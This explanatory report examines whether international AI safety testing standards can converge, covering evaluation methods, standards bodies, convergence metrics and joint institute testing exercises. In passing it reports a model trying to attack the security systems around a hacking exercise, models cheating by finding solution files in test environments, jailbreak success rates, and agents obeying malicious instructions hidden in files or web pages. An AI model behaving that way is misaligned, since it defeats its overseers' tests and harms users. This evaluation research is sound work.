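# How far international standards for AI safety testing can converge

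## How AI safety tests work and who writes standards for them

An AI safety evaluation is a procedure that measures what an AI model can do, or tends to do, to judge a risk. AI companies evaluate their own models before release, and since 2023 several governments have set up institutes that also run evaluations. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Testers in different countries still use different methods, and governments, standards bodies and companies are each writing rules for how to test. How similar those rules can become depends on whether the goal is for testers to run the same test, accept each other's results, or agree on which results are safe enough.

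### One evaluation, stage by stage

In August 2026, OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, tested the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra, a model it was preparing to release. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking test on the same model and reported the result in December.

An evaluation starts from a risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous AI abilities, covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. It applies only to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The fear about hacking is that a lone attacker could use a capable model against military or industrial systems.

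Nobody can measure a catastrophe that has not happened, so testers measure something that stands in for it, called the construct. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network") is a group of government testing bodies. In its July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the Network advises evaluators to define the construct before they begin, because the definition limits what anyone can conclude from the results. For OpenAI's model Astra, the construct was the ability to find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks with no person guiding each step. OpenAI also measured a tendency, by planting tempting targets around a very hard hacking exercise to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*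 (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

OpenAI and AISI set different kinds of tasks. OpenAI used ExploitBench, on which a model has to build attacks from known flaws, and Astra scored 100%. A perfect score is hard to interpret because the model may have seen the answers in its training data, and because the test can no longer distinguish that model from a stronger one, which testers call saturation. OpenAI was worried about the training data, so it put together a new set of 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. AISI used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which has strong defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has no deliberately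 planted way in.

The ability a model shows in a test depends on elicitation, which means prompting, equipping or tuning the model to show what it can do. OpenAI's published scores for Astra come from a version with special access for cybersecurity work, not from the default product. AISI switched off the model's safeguards. Results also depend on the computing budget. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, on an easier 32-step network attack in April 2026, the model was still making progress when it reached the cap of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* predicts further gains beyond the cap, so the measured ability depended partly on the budget. Testers can also overdo elicitation by tuning their prompts to the questions they will score. As a starting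 point, the Network suggests tuning on 70–80% of the items and keeping the rest unseen for the final result.

AISI placed the model on a machine attached to the Zero Energy network and gave it only an objective, with no login credentials. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Small faults in a set-up can change what a test measures. In this one, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network also had no human defenders. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but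 weaker evidence of whether they could get in.

Scoring was simple in this case because a tester could check the result against an answer key. The model had to recover one password hash, the scrambled form in which a computer stores an administrator's password. Other work needs human judgement. OpenAI, for example, had experts lead the assessment of Astra's attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. For open-ended written answers, testers often have another AI model judge them using a detailed marking scheme, and the Network tells testers to compare a sample of its verdicts with human ones. Scoring against an answer key can also miss cheating, because a model that finds a solution file left in the test environment gets the same mark as one that solved the problem. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

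The threshold is the result at which a rule requires safeguards, delay or refusal of release. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". A model is Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. The definition includes no number, so a score of 100% on ExploitBench does not by itself make a model Critical; people have to judge whether the evidence as a whole amounts to "many" systems. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra met it.

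The last step is deciding how to act on the results. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. In August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and delayed parts of the model's development and release. In September it judged the new safeguards sufficient and planned a release in which only a small group of testers would at first get the most advanced hacking functions. OpenAI built the model, wrote the threshold, interpreted the results and made the decision.

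### What a standard is and what it can fix

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish technical standards for products ranging from shipping containers to software. They define a standard as a document, "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, to achieve the best possible order in a given context. Roberts and Ziosi use this narrow definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study based on 50 interviews with AI standards experts. Some scholars also count business groups' rules as standards when those rules have an international effect.

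A standard differs from laws, official guidance, benchmarks and company safety frameworks in that it is agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body. A law binds everyone it covers, while a standard is voluntary until a law or contract refers to it. Legislators often refer to standards to avoid writing the technical detail themselves. Public bodies issue official guidance, such as the Network's document, without a standards body's approval. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method. It is a test rather than a rule about testing, though a standard may refer to one. A company's safety framework binds only that company, which can rewrite it alone, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it changed the list of abilities it tracks.

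Any of these documents can specify one stage of an evaluation and leave the rest open. OpenAI's framework specifies the risk, the threshold and the decision-makers, but lets testers choose the tasks. ExploitBench supplies tasks and scoring but does not define what score is too dangerous. The Network wants testers to score every model they compare in the same way, but lets prompts and settings vary when the aim is to find a model's best performance. The first guidance that the Network's members have agreed on does not cover how to interpret results, or tests like Zero Energy that involve agents (models that use tools and act over many steps). The members plan to take up agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

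Which stage of testing a standard fixes makes a practical difference. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also examined GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, but with different tasks from AISI's. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges in one suite, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, and solved none at the top level, "Elite". In AISI's test for the same risk, the model succeeded every time. Neither result is wrong, but if a standard fixed only the wording of the threshold, two honest testers could reach opposite verdicts.

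### The bodies that write the rules

ISO and IEC set up a joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. Roberts and Ziosi count 45 participating countries and 25 observers, and their interviewees said an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months. In November 2025 the committee published an overview of how to apply existing software-testing standards to AI systems (ISO, 2025). The overview is a "technical specification", which ISO uses when experts have not yet reached full technical consensus. A companion part on verification and validation was still a draft in February 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026).

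The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to fill in the details of the European Union's AI Act. A company that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. CEN and CENELEC will adopt some ISO/IEC standards unchanged, but others do not meet the Act's needs, so Roberts and Ziosi expect some divergence between European and international standards.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the same Act. Companies can use a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its safety chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and to be valid both within the test and outside it, and leaves the choice of tasks largely to the developer.

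AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study how to test them. The UK and the US founded theirs in 2023. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions that now have an institute or something similar. The British institute, AISI, studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

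The Network started in November 2024 and was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. It has ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya, the UK and the US. China is not a member. The Network publishes guidance and its members have run joint tests, but it cannot impose binding rules on them.

The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the US commerce secretary directed it to write guidelines on AI security and help industry develop voluntary standards (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026). CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

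In China, a national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, drafts the technical rules for generative AI security. In 2024 it issued basic security requirements for public AI services, under which providers test their models' answers to a bank of questions.

Companies also write rules together. Several leading developers founded the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes reports on managing severe risks. The engineering consortium MLCommons produces safety benchmarks and has a formal liaison with SC 42. These groups work faster than the official standards bodies and more closely with developers. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from the official bodies.

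### Reasons for and against convergence

The simplest argument for common rules is that they would reduce the cost of testing. A developer that sells in many countries may have to repeat much the same test for each one, with different software and paperwork, and a single run can take days. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues that standardised evaluations would cut these costs even if one country requires testing and another leaves it voluntary, and would make it easier for new companies to enter the market.

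Roberts and Ziosi warn of "forum shopping", in which a company or state chooses whichever of several overlapping sets of rules suits it best. A developer could seek approval where the test tasks are easiest or the elicitation is weakest, then present the result elsewhere as proof of safety.

AI risks also cross borders, most clearly with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expects open-weight models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, because such models trail the most advanced ones by four to six months. Strict tests at home give a country little protection from open-weight models developed in countries with weak tests.

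However, convergence could lead everyone to adopt the same wrong test. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by more than a hundred experts, found that current evaluations often fail to predict how a model performs in real use. When testers work differently, one tester's mistake may show up as a disagreement with another. Zero Energy's misconfigured router affected one institute's results. If ten institutes had copied the same network, all ten would have reported the same inflated figure, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. Irregular's lower scores on other tasks are useful for this reason. Shared methods can also narrow what testers look for. The Network cautions that automated scoring draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can grade.

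The objection is strongest against shared test tasks and much weaker against shared rules for recording a model's version, settings and full logs, because an outsider needs those records to find the mistake.

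## What convergence means and how to measure it

### Three kinds of convergence

Technical uniformity means different testers run the same test the same way and get the same result, within stated error. Compatibility means the tests differ, but one jurisdiction (a country, a US state or a bloc such as the EU) can use or accept another's results. Value agreement means jurisdictions agree on which risks matter and how much risk is acceptable. Governments can have any one of these without the other two.

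Suppose two countries run the same hacking test on the same model, with the same tasks, computing budget and scoring, and both measure a success rate of 50%. One country requires safeguards at 40%, so the developer has to add them there, while the other requires them only at 70%, so the developer can release the model there without them. The countries measure the model in the same way but regulate it differently. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary of technical terms, has an entry for this situation, *comparable standards* (2013), which covers standards from different bodies that assess the same characteristics by the same methods but set different requirements. Anyone can compare those requirements directly, but a note to the entry specifies that such standards are not harmonized.

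Frontier AI law already contains an example, though it concerns which models the rules cover and not a safety test. The EU, California and New York all count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the threshold for the EU's heaviest obligations at 10²⁵ operations and the two states' threshold at 10²⁶. CSIS cites an outside estimate that about 15 models were between the two thresholds in May 2026 and three were above the higher one. All of these models fall under the EU's heaviest obligations, and at most three fall under the state laws.

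However, countries with the same values can still set different thresholds. A country with well-defended hospitals and power stations might set a higher hacking threshold than its neighbour and end up with the same risk of harm.

The two countries with the identical test could also refuse each other's results. If one country's law requires a domestic laboratory to do the testing, the developer has to repeat the test there, even though everyone expects the same score.

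Suppose one country tests models on a simulated company network, another tests them on a set of known software flaws, and both decide that a certain model needs safeguards. OpenAI and AISI similarly used different methods and both found severe hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra. But one shared verdict is weak evidence that two tests are compatible. Almost any test will flag an extremely capable model and clear a very weak one, so disagreements will show up with the models in between. Before relying on a foreign test, a country needs reason to expect that its own test would give the same verdict on the next model too. Electropedia's term *harmonized standards* (2013) is close to this idea, covering standards from different bodies that allow "mutual understanding of test results" even if they differ in substance.

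Compatibility does not require shared values either. A country can accept a foreign laboratory's score of 50% as accurate and then apply its own threshold to it.

Governments can also agree on a principle without testing anything. At the UK's AI safety summit in 2023, they issued the Bletchley Declaration, which CSIS describes as a commitment to risk-based policies. Such agreement may break down when governments have to choose a numerical threshold. Roberts and Ziosi, whose case study is fairness in language models, point out that no universal formula defines a fair outcome and that discrimination laws vary widely between countries. Two governments can both promise fair AI, calculate the same statistic for how differently a model treats men and women, and disagree about whether the gap is lawful.

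The incentives differ as well. Railway companies have good reason to agree on a gauge, because trains cannot run across a change of gauge. Roberts and Ziosi note that AI models from different companies seldom need to work together in this way. Most safety tests are meant to limit harm, and standards of that kind usually need pressure from regulators, customers or public opinion. A uniform test is therefore unlikely to spread just because it is convenient. Compatibility has more commercial appeal because it spares developers repeat tests.

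### Degree, direction and scope

Political scientists have worked out how to measure convergence in other fields, mostly environmental policy. *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) defines convergence as the growing similarity of policies over time, so two countries that have always had the same rule have not converged. The degree of convergence is the fall in the standard deviation of the policies between two dates. Its direction is the shift in their mean, towards stricter or laxer rules. Its scope is the number of countries and policies that a given cause affects, out of all those under study.

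The standard deviation measures how far values typically are from their mean. It is the square root of the average squared difference from the mean. Four imaginary jurisdictions, A to D, run the same hacking test, scored from 0 to 100, and require safeguards at scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 respectively. A lower threshold is stricter because it covers weaker models. The mean threshold is 50, the differences from it are −30, −10, 10 and 30, their squares average 500, and the standard deviation is 22.4. The table shows how these figures change if the jurisdictions change their thresholds.

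| Hypothetical case | A | B | C | D | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 50 | 22.4 |
| All four move closer | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 37.5 | 5.6 |
| All four tighten by 10 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 40 | 22.4 |
| Three agree on 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 80 | 42.5 | 21.7 |
| Three agree on 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 35 | 26.0 |

When all four move closer, the deviation falls by three quarters and the rules become stricter on average. But A has loosened its rule from 20 to 30, and people there might reasonably object. When all four tighten by 10 points, the rules become stricter but the deviation stays the same.

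When A, B and C agree on 30 and D stays at 80, the deviation among the three falls from 16.3 to zero, but the deviation across all four barely changes. For this reason, Holzinger and Knill calculate the degree of convergence only among the countries that a cause of convergence affects, such as the members of a treaty, and report the scope separately. They also warn that a group can converge on a point far from other countries. If the three choose 20 instead, the deviation across all four rises to 26.0. The members of the Network could likewise agree on everything while the gap between them and China grew.

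New York amended its frontier AI law in March 2026 to adopt California's wording, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. The amendment dropped a minimum training cost of $100 million and the law's coverage of distilled models (models trained on the outputs of stronger ones). This made the two states' definitions more alike, but the EU's training-compute threshold remained ten times lower than theirs.

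Other measures can give a different answer for the same figures. *Theoretical framework*, a later book chapter by Holzinger and Knill, describes three. Beta-convergence means that laggards catch up with leaders, as D does by tightening 35 points when all four move closer. Gamma-convergence depends on how far countries change rank. The four keep their ranks, so by this measure they have not converged. Delta-convergence means that countries move closer to a chosen model, such as the strictest country. B, C and D start an average of 40 points from A and finish 10 points from it, though 10 points of that change come from A's own loosening.

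The direction of convergence is meaningful only if people agree on which standards are stricter. Holzinger and Knill mention media regulation, where limits on harmful content compete with freedom of information. Tests of what a chatbot may say about politics raise the same difficulty. Tests for hacking mostly avoid it, since few governments would consider easier hacking an improvement.

How much convergence a researcher finds also depends on how finely they describe the policy. In *Theoretical framework*, Holzinger and Knill expect the most convergence in whether countries have a policy at all, less in the instruments they use, and least in the exact settings, because there are so many possible settings. CSIS's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks for frontier AI fits this. All nine have developers write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. The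 instruments differ. Illinois requires outside evaluation, while California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used it. The settings differ more. California normally gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and New York 72 hours, while the EU's Code of Practice allows two to 15 days depending on the harm.

All these measures concern the rules governments adopt. Holzinger and Knill leave out the rules' effects, because many other things influence them, and warn that adopting a programme is a poor predictor of carrying it out. Four jurisdictions could all adopt a threshold of 40 even though only one has a laboratory that can run the test. The standard deviation would be zero, but nobody would check a dangerous model in the other three. CSIS reports that major developers already follow many of the measures the laws have in common. It also cites a 2025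 index in which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, judged the industry badly unprepared. The index is not evidence against most of the state laws, which were too new, but it is a reason to measure effects separately, for example by counting how often a high score led a developer to add safeguards.

### Putting scores on a common scale

The arithmetic for the four jurisdictions assumes that a score of 40 means the same in each. If each used its own test, all four could write a threshold of 40 into law, giving a standard deviation of zero, yet one might stop a model that another allowed. For example, a 40% threshold would have stopped GPT-6 Astra on AISI's simulated network but allowed it on Irregular's medium and hard challenges. Thresholds of 30 on one test and 70 on another could also be equally strict. Neither the mean nor the standard deviation measures strictness until the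 scores are on a common scale.

Yee and Cramer (2026), in *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales*, address the same problem in American schools. Each US state sets its own pass mark for proficiency, and most use their own tests, so nobody can compare the pass marks directly. However, samples of pupils in every state also take a federal test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), scored from 0 to 500. If 70% of a state's pupils meet the state's standard, Yee and Cramer find the NAEP score that the top 70% of pupils in that state reached. They treat this score, 241 in their illustration, as equivalent to the state's pass mark.

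Putting the pass marks on one scale makes convergence measurable. For reading in the fourth grade (ages nine to ten), the gap between the highest and lowest state standards was 76 points in 2013, 38 in 2019 and 49 in 2022. The standards also rose. Of the 48 states with data for all three years, 22 had a standard at or above the federal "Basic" level in 2013, and 46 did in 2022. So the standards converged upwards and then diverged somewhat. The gap is a cruder measure than the standard deviation because it depends only on the two extreme states.

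The method would be hard to apply to AI because it needs a large population that takes both tests. The estimate that CSIS cites includes only about 18 models above 10²⁵ operations, so each model changes the pass rate by more than five percentage points. The school mapping is imprecise even with far more test-takers. Yee and Cramer caution that states with the same test and pass mark can get different federal equivalents, partly because of sampling and differences in teaching. AI testing has the added problem that institutes running the same test on the same model have measured different scores.

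### What makes rules grow alike

Holzinger and Knill distinguish five causes of convergence: imposition, legal harmonisation, regulatory competition, transnational communication and independent problem-solving.

Imposition occurs when an outside political actor forces a government to adopt a policy. It requires an imbalance of power and often involves an exchange, such as a loan in return for a reform. *The international sources of policy convergence* (Busch and Jörgens, 2005) gives the example of the World Bank, which from 1992 required borrowers to prepare a national environmental action plan. Other donors made similar demands, and by 2003 all 18 central and eastern European countries in the study had a plan. The United Nations also called on its members to adopt sustainable development strategies, but could not enforce this, and only ten of the 18 did so. The comparison slightly overstates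 the effect of imposition, because most of these governments were already busy with the donors' plans when the UN set its deadline.

In legal harmonisation, governments negotiate a common rule, bind themselves to it in international law and then comply. This meaning is stronger than Electropedia's, which involves no legal duty. The rules converge more if the law is precise and someone can enforce it. Holzinger and Knill expect a minimum standard to make rules stricter on average, because lax countries have to meet it and strict ones can stay above it. A single standard for everyone should leave the average about the same, since such a standard is usually a compromise between strict and lax countries.

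Mutual recognition is a formal promise to accept another jurisdiction's test results or certificates as if they were one's own. It fits badly into this scheme, and Holzinger and Knill leave it out of their analysis of harmonisation because it lets each country keep its own rules, which may then drift apart. Two countries could therefore become fully compatible while the standard deviation of their rules stayed the same or grew.

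Regulatory competition occurs when governments adjust their rules because companies might otherwise lose business or move abroad. Holzinger and Knill classify pressure from multinational companies as competition rather than imposition, since companies have no political power to force a government. They expect competition to weaken rules about how a company makes a product. Rules about the product itself could become stricter or weaker, because a strict country can sometimes keep out products that do not meet its standard. AI testing rules could be of either kind. A rule that a model must pass a test before anyone sells it in a country applies wherever the developer built it. A developer might escape a rule about testing models for internal use by moving the work elsewhere.

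Transnational communication requires only an exchange of information. A government may learn from another's experience, develop a solution jointly with foreign experts, copy a popular policy to avoid being left behind, or follow an international body's recommendations. CSIS's explanation for the similarity between European and American frontier AI rules fits this category. CSIS calls the process "coevolution" and doubts that the EU simply exported its model, because many of the same people and companies took part on both sides. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice.

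Independent problem-solving means that governments respond alike to the same problem without knowing of each other's choices, as people in a rainstorm all open their umbrellas. Holzinger and Knill expect it to produce only loose similarity, since governments may choose different solutions to the same problem. A researcher who thinks that countries influenced each other has to rule this explanation out. Busch and Jörgens try to do so for environment ministries, which governments founded in large numbers in the early 1970s and early 1990s. Pollution had not suddenly worsened at those times, but the UN had held major environmental conferences. They admit that this timing does not prove influence. For frontier AI, independent problem-solving is an even less likely explanation, because the same few companies advise most of the governments concerned.

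In *Environmental Policy Convergence*, Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008) tested part of the scheme on 40 environmental measures in 24 industrialised countries between 1970 and 2000. Policies converged strongly. Legal harmonisation was the main cause and communication contributed considerably, while regulatory competition did not seem to matter. Limits on heavy metals in industrial waste water, for instance, became stricter and more alike without any binding international rule, and Hungary copied Germany's. This is encouraging for bodies such as the Network that can only issue guidance. But many of the countries belonged to the EU, whose courts can enforce EU law, and the changes took place over 30 years. A limit on a heavy metal also stays meaningful for much longer than a test that new models may saturate within months.

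Busch and Jörgens sort the causes of convergence into three classes, according to who writes the rule and how free a government is to refuse it. In harmonisation, governments write the rule that they themselves must obey. In imposition, an outsider writes it. In diffusion, each government decides for itself but takes account of what others have done. They leave independent problem-solving outside the three classes and treat it as the "null hypothesis", the explanation to reject before claiming any international influence.

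People who discuss AI standards more often speak of negotiation, imposition and self-regulation. The first two correspond to the academic terms roughly as follows.

| Holzinger and Knill | Busch and Jörgens | Ordinary term |
|---|---|---|
| Imposition | Imposition | Imposition |
| Legal harmonisation | Harmonisation | Negotiation that ends in binding rules |
| Transnational communication | Diffusion | Negotiation that ends in guidance, or copying without negotiation |
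| Regulatory competition | Closest to diffusion | Market pressure |
| Independent problem-solving | Null hypothesis | None |

Negotiation covers two different causes of convergence, because talks can end in a treaty or in advice. Busch and Jörgens place negotiation under harmonisation, but the Network's members negotiate guidance that each is free to ignore, which is closer to diffusion. Negotiation is also hard to separate from imposition. Holzinger and Knill drop imposition as a separate cause in *Theoretical framework*, partly because some states are nearly always more powerful than others in international talks. They point out that scholars describe the EU's eastern enlargement as conditional on adopting EU law but rarely describe earlier enlargements this way, even though they had the same condition.

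Self-regulation fits neither scheme well, because both explain why governments adopt policies. If every leading developer adopted the same hacking test, no government's rules would have changed, and the standard deviation across countries would stay the same. The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell, whom Busch and Jörgens discuss, offer a better starting point. They argue that organisations become alike through pressure from those they depend on, imitation, and shared professional norms. All three could operate among AI companies, for instance when one company copies a rival's safety framework or hires its testers. A researcher could measure the result by comparing companies instead of countries, though thresholds without a number, such as OpenAI's "Critical", would be hard to include.

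The political scientists' figures include self-regulation only when governments write company practice into law. CSIS finds that this has happened in the United States, where most state bills that became law were modest and matched what the industry already did.

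## Running the same test and getting the same result

Technical uniformity is the easiest kind of convergence to check by experiment, because several institutes can run the same test on the same model and compare their scores. The Network's members have held three joint exercises, which covered school-level questions in late 2024, harmful requests in ten languages in early 2025, and AI agents later that year. Their results agreed most closely where every question had one right answer.

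### The 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from the US company Meta. They published the results through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called.

All three institutes ran GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to see whether a model makes up answers. Neither test measures dangerous capabilities, and the institutes thought both were probably saturated. They used them anyway because they wanted to learn how to test together.

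On GSM8K, each team gave the model eight solved examples and had it reason step by step before answering. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Yet the Americans measured 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporeans 89.9%. The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to two details. Their scoring programs used different methods to find the final answer in the model's text. The teams had also set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and a low limit can cut a model off before it answers. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Its share of questions marked wrong fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than half of the model's apparent mistakes had come from the test set-up.

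A small difference remained. With the stated margins of error, the British score lies between 94.2% and 95.4% and the American score between 95.9% and 96.9%. These ranges do not overlap, so strictly speaking the two institutes still did not get the same result. The British team apparently used different solved examples, which may explain the difference.

The gaps on SQuAD2.0 were wider. Its F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (how much of the model's answer is right) and R is recall (how much of the right answer the model gave). A model needs both to be high to score well. The teams scored answers the same way but deliberately prompted the model differently.

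| Institute | Solved examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | SQuAD2.0 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Prescriptive | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

If all three countries legally required safeguards at a score of 80, the developer would have to add them in the United States but not in Britain or Singapore, for the same model and the same questions. Any threshold in the 9.4-point range between 73.3 and 82.7 would divide the three countries. On GSM8K, the equivalent range was 6.5 points before debugging and 1.6 points after.

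### Errors and choices

Debugging could not have removed the difference between the British and American scores on SQuAD2.0, because neither team had made a mistake. Singapore's first mathematics score was an error, and the team corrected it once the cause was clear. But the British team could read every American transcript and still defend its plain prompt because many users write that way, while the American team could defend its more elaborate prompt because it produced a result closer to what the model can do.

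Only an agreed protocol removes differences like this. The institutes discussed pre-registration, which means agreeing on written methods before the test begins. They also tried reporting a spread of scores across several ways of prompting. A spread describes the model more fully, but a law with a single threshold still has to specify which point in the spread counts.

Testers who agree on a protocol can also underestimate a model's ability. If all three teams had used the British prompt, they would presumably all have measured about 73 and missed that the model could reach 82.7, so no country with a threshold of 80 would have required safeguards. For a dangerous ability, this is worse than getting inconsistent results, because an attacker can use the better prompt. Testers therefore face a trade-off between using identical prompts, which makes results comparable, and using whatever prompt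 elicits the most from each model.

The pilot cannot show how much each part of the American prompt mattered, because the team changed the instructions and the reasoning together. It also did not test reproducibility across languages, since only the American team ran the third test, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the team had supplied its examples of reasoning in English for every language. The members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests.

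### Harmful requests in ten languages

The second exercise covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from nine of the Network's ten members, all but the United States. The participants tested two open models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Google's Gemma 2, and published each model's scores without naming the model.

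The full set had 699 prompts. Some were requests for help with violent crime, other crimes, breaches of privacy or theft of intellectual property. Others were jailbreaks, which are meant to make a model ignore its instructions. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin runs. Most of the scores came from a single set-up, so the exercise is mainly evidence about translation and scoring.

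Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and annotators at the institutes then judged the same answers. Where they disagreed, the annotators' judgment counted. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. The models did worst against jailbreaks. When the Japanese institute ran the jailbreaks itself, they succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

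The AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). In the most common type of disagreement, the tested model opened with a warning but then gave harmful details, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

These percentages can hide a bias in one direction. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the annotators marked 81 as unacceptable. The AI judge marked only 41, all of which the annotators had also marked. The model's acceptability rate was 89.8% by the judge's count and 79.8% by the annotators'. Under a rule requiring 85%, the model would pass in a country that relies on the AI judge and fail in one that relies on people. The true disagreement may be larger, because the Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked.

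People also disagreed with one another. When asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright enforcement, a model gave similar answers in English and French. The English annotator thought the answer was too vague to act on, while the French annotator thought it was detailed enough. In Korea, four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between verdicts in English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, rather than to disagreement between people.

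The Canadian team found that one prompt assumed copyright protects T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, a problem that better annotation would not solve. In Canada, that copyright expired at the start of 2016, so the prompt did not test for malicious use there as intended. Testers in two countries can give a model the same words and still run different tests, because local law determines whether the request is harmful. They could drop such prompts or write a local version for each country, but the local versions would not be identical tests.

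### Agents that leak, defraud and hack

The third exercise moved from testing models' answers to testing agents' actions. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, with the same nine members taking part. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on hacking.

In Singapore's strand, two models worked as agents in nine languages. These were the previous ten without Cantonese and Malay, plus Hindi. Each model had 156 tasks per language and a set of simulated tools, such as one for sending email. In some tasks, the user asked for something malicious. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. The remaining tasks were harmless but easy to carry out unsafely, such as sending data to a person who shares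 a name with someone else on the contact list.

The larger, closed model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, with a mean of 46%. The smaller, open model passed 14% to 35%, with a mean of 23%. These rates are lower than those in the language exercise, though the models and tasks were different.

The meaning of a pass also varied. Agents were supposed to refuse malicious requests but not harmless ones. An agent that failed a harmless task through incompetence could lose marks for safety, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed in execution. Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. The smaller model did better in Farsi than in English on tasks involving sensitive information. The Canadian annotators suspected that this was because it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and they expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they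 get better at the language. The French team recommended reporting a separate pass rate for each kind of task, because a single overall rate is very hard to interpret.

Scoring was less reliable than in the language exercise. Two AI judges assessed everything the agents did. Depending on the language, the first disagreed with the human annotators in 15–36% of cases and the second in 23–41%. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives averages of about 23% and 28%. Some disagreements arose when an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask the user a question. The human annotators marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some of the AI judges marked it as a pass because the agent had not finished the task.

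Translation also introduced errors. The teams had to translate parts of the tools' code as well as the tasks. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could stop working. Shared debugging can remove such faults, as it did in the pilot, but it can't resolve disagreements over whether to count a half-finished fraud as a fraud.

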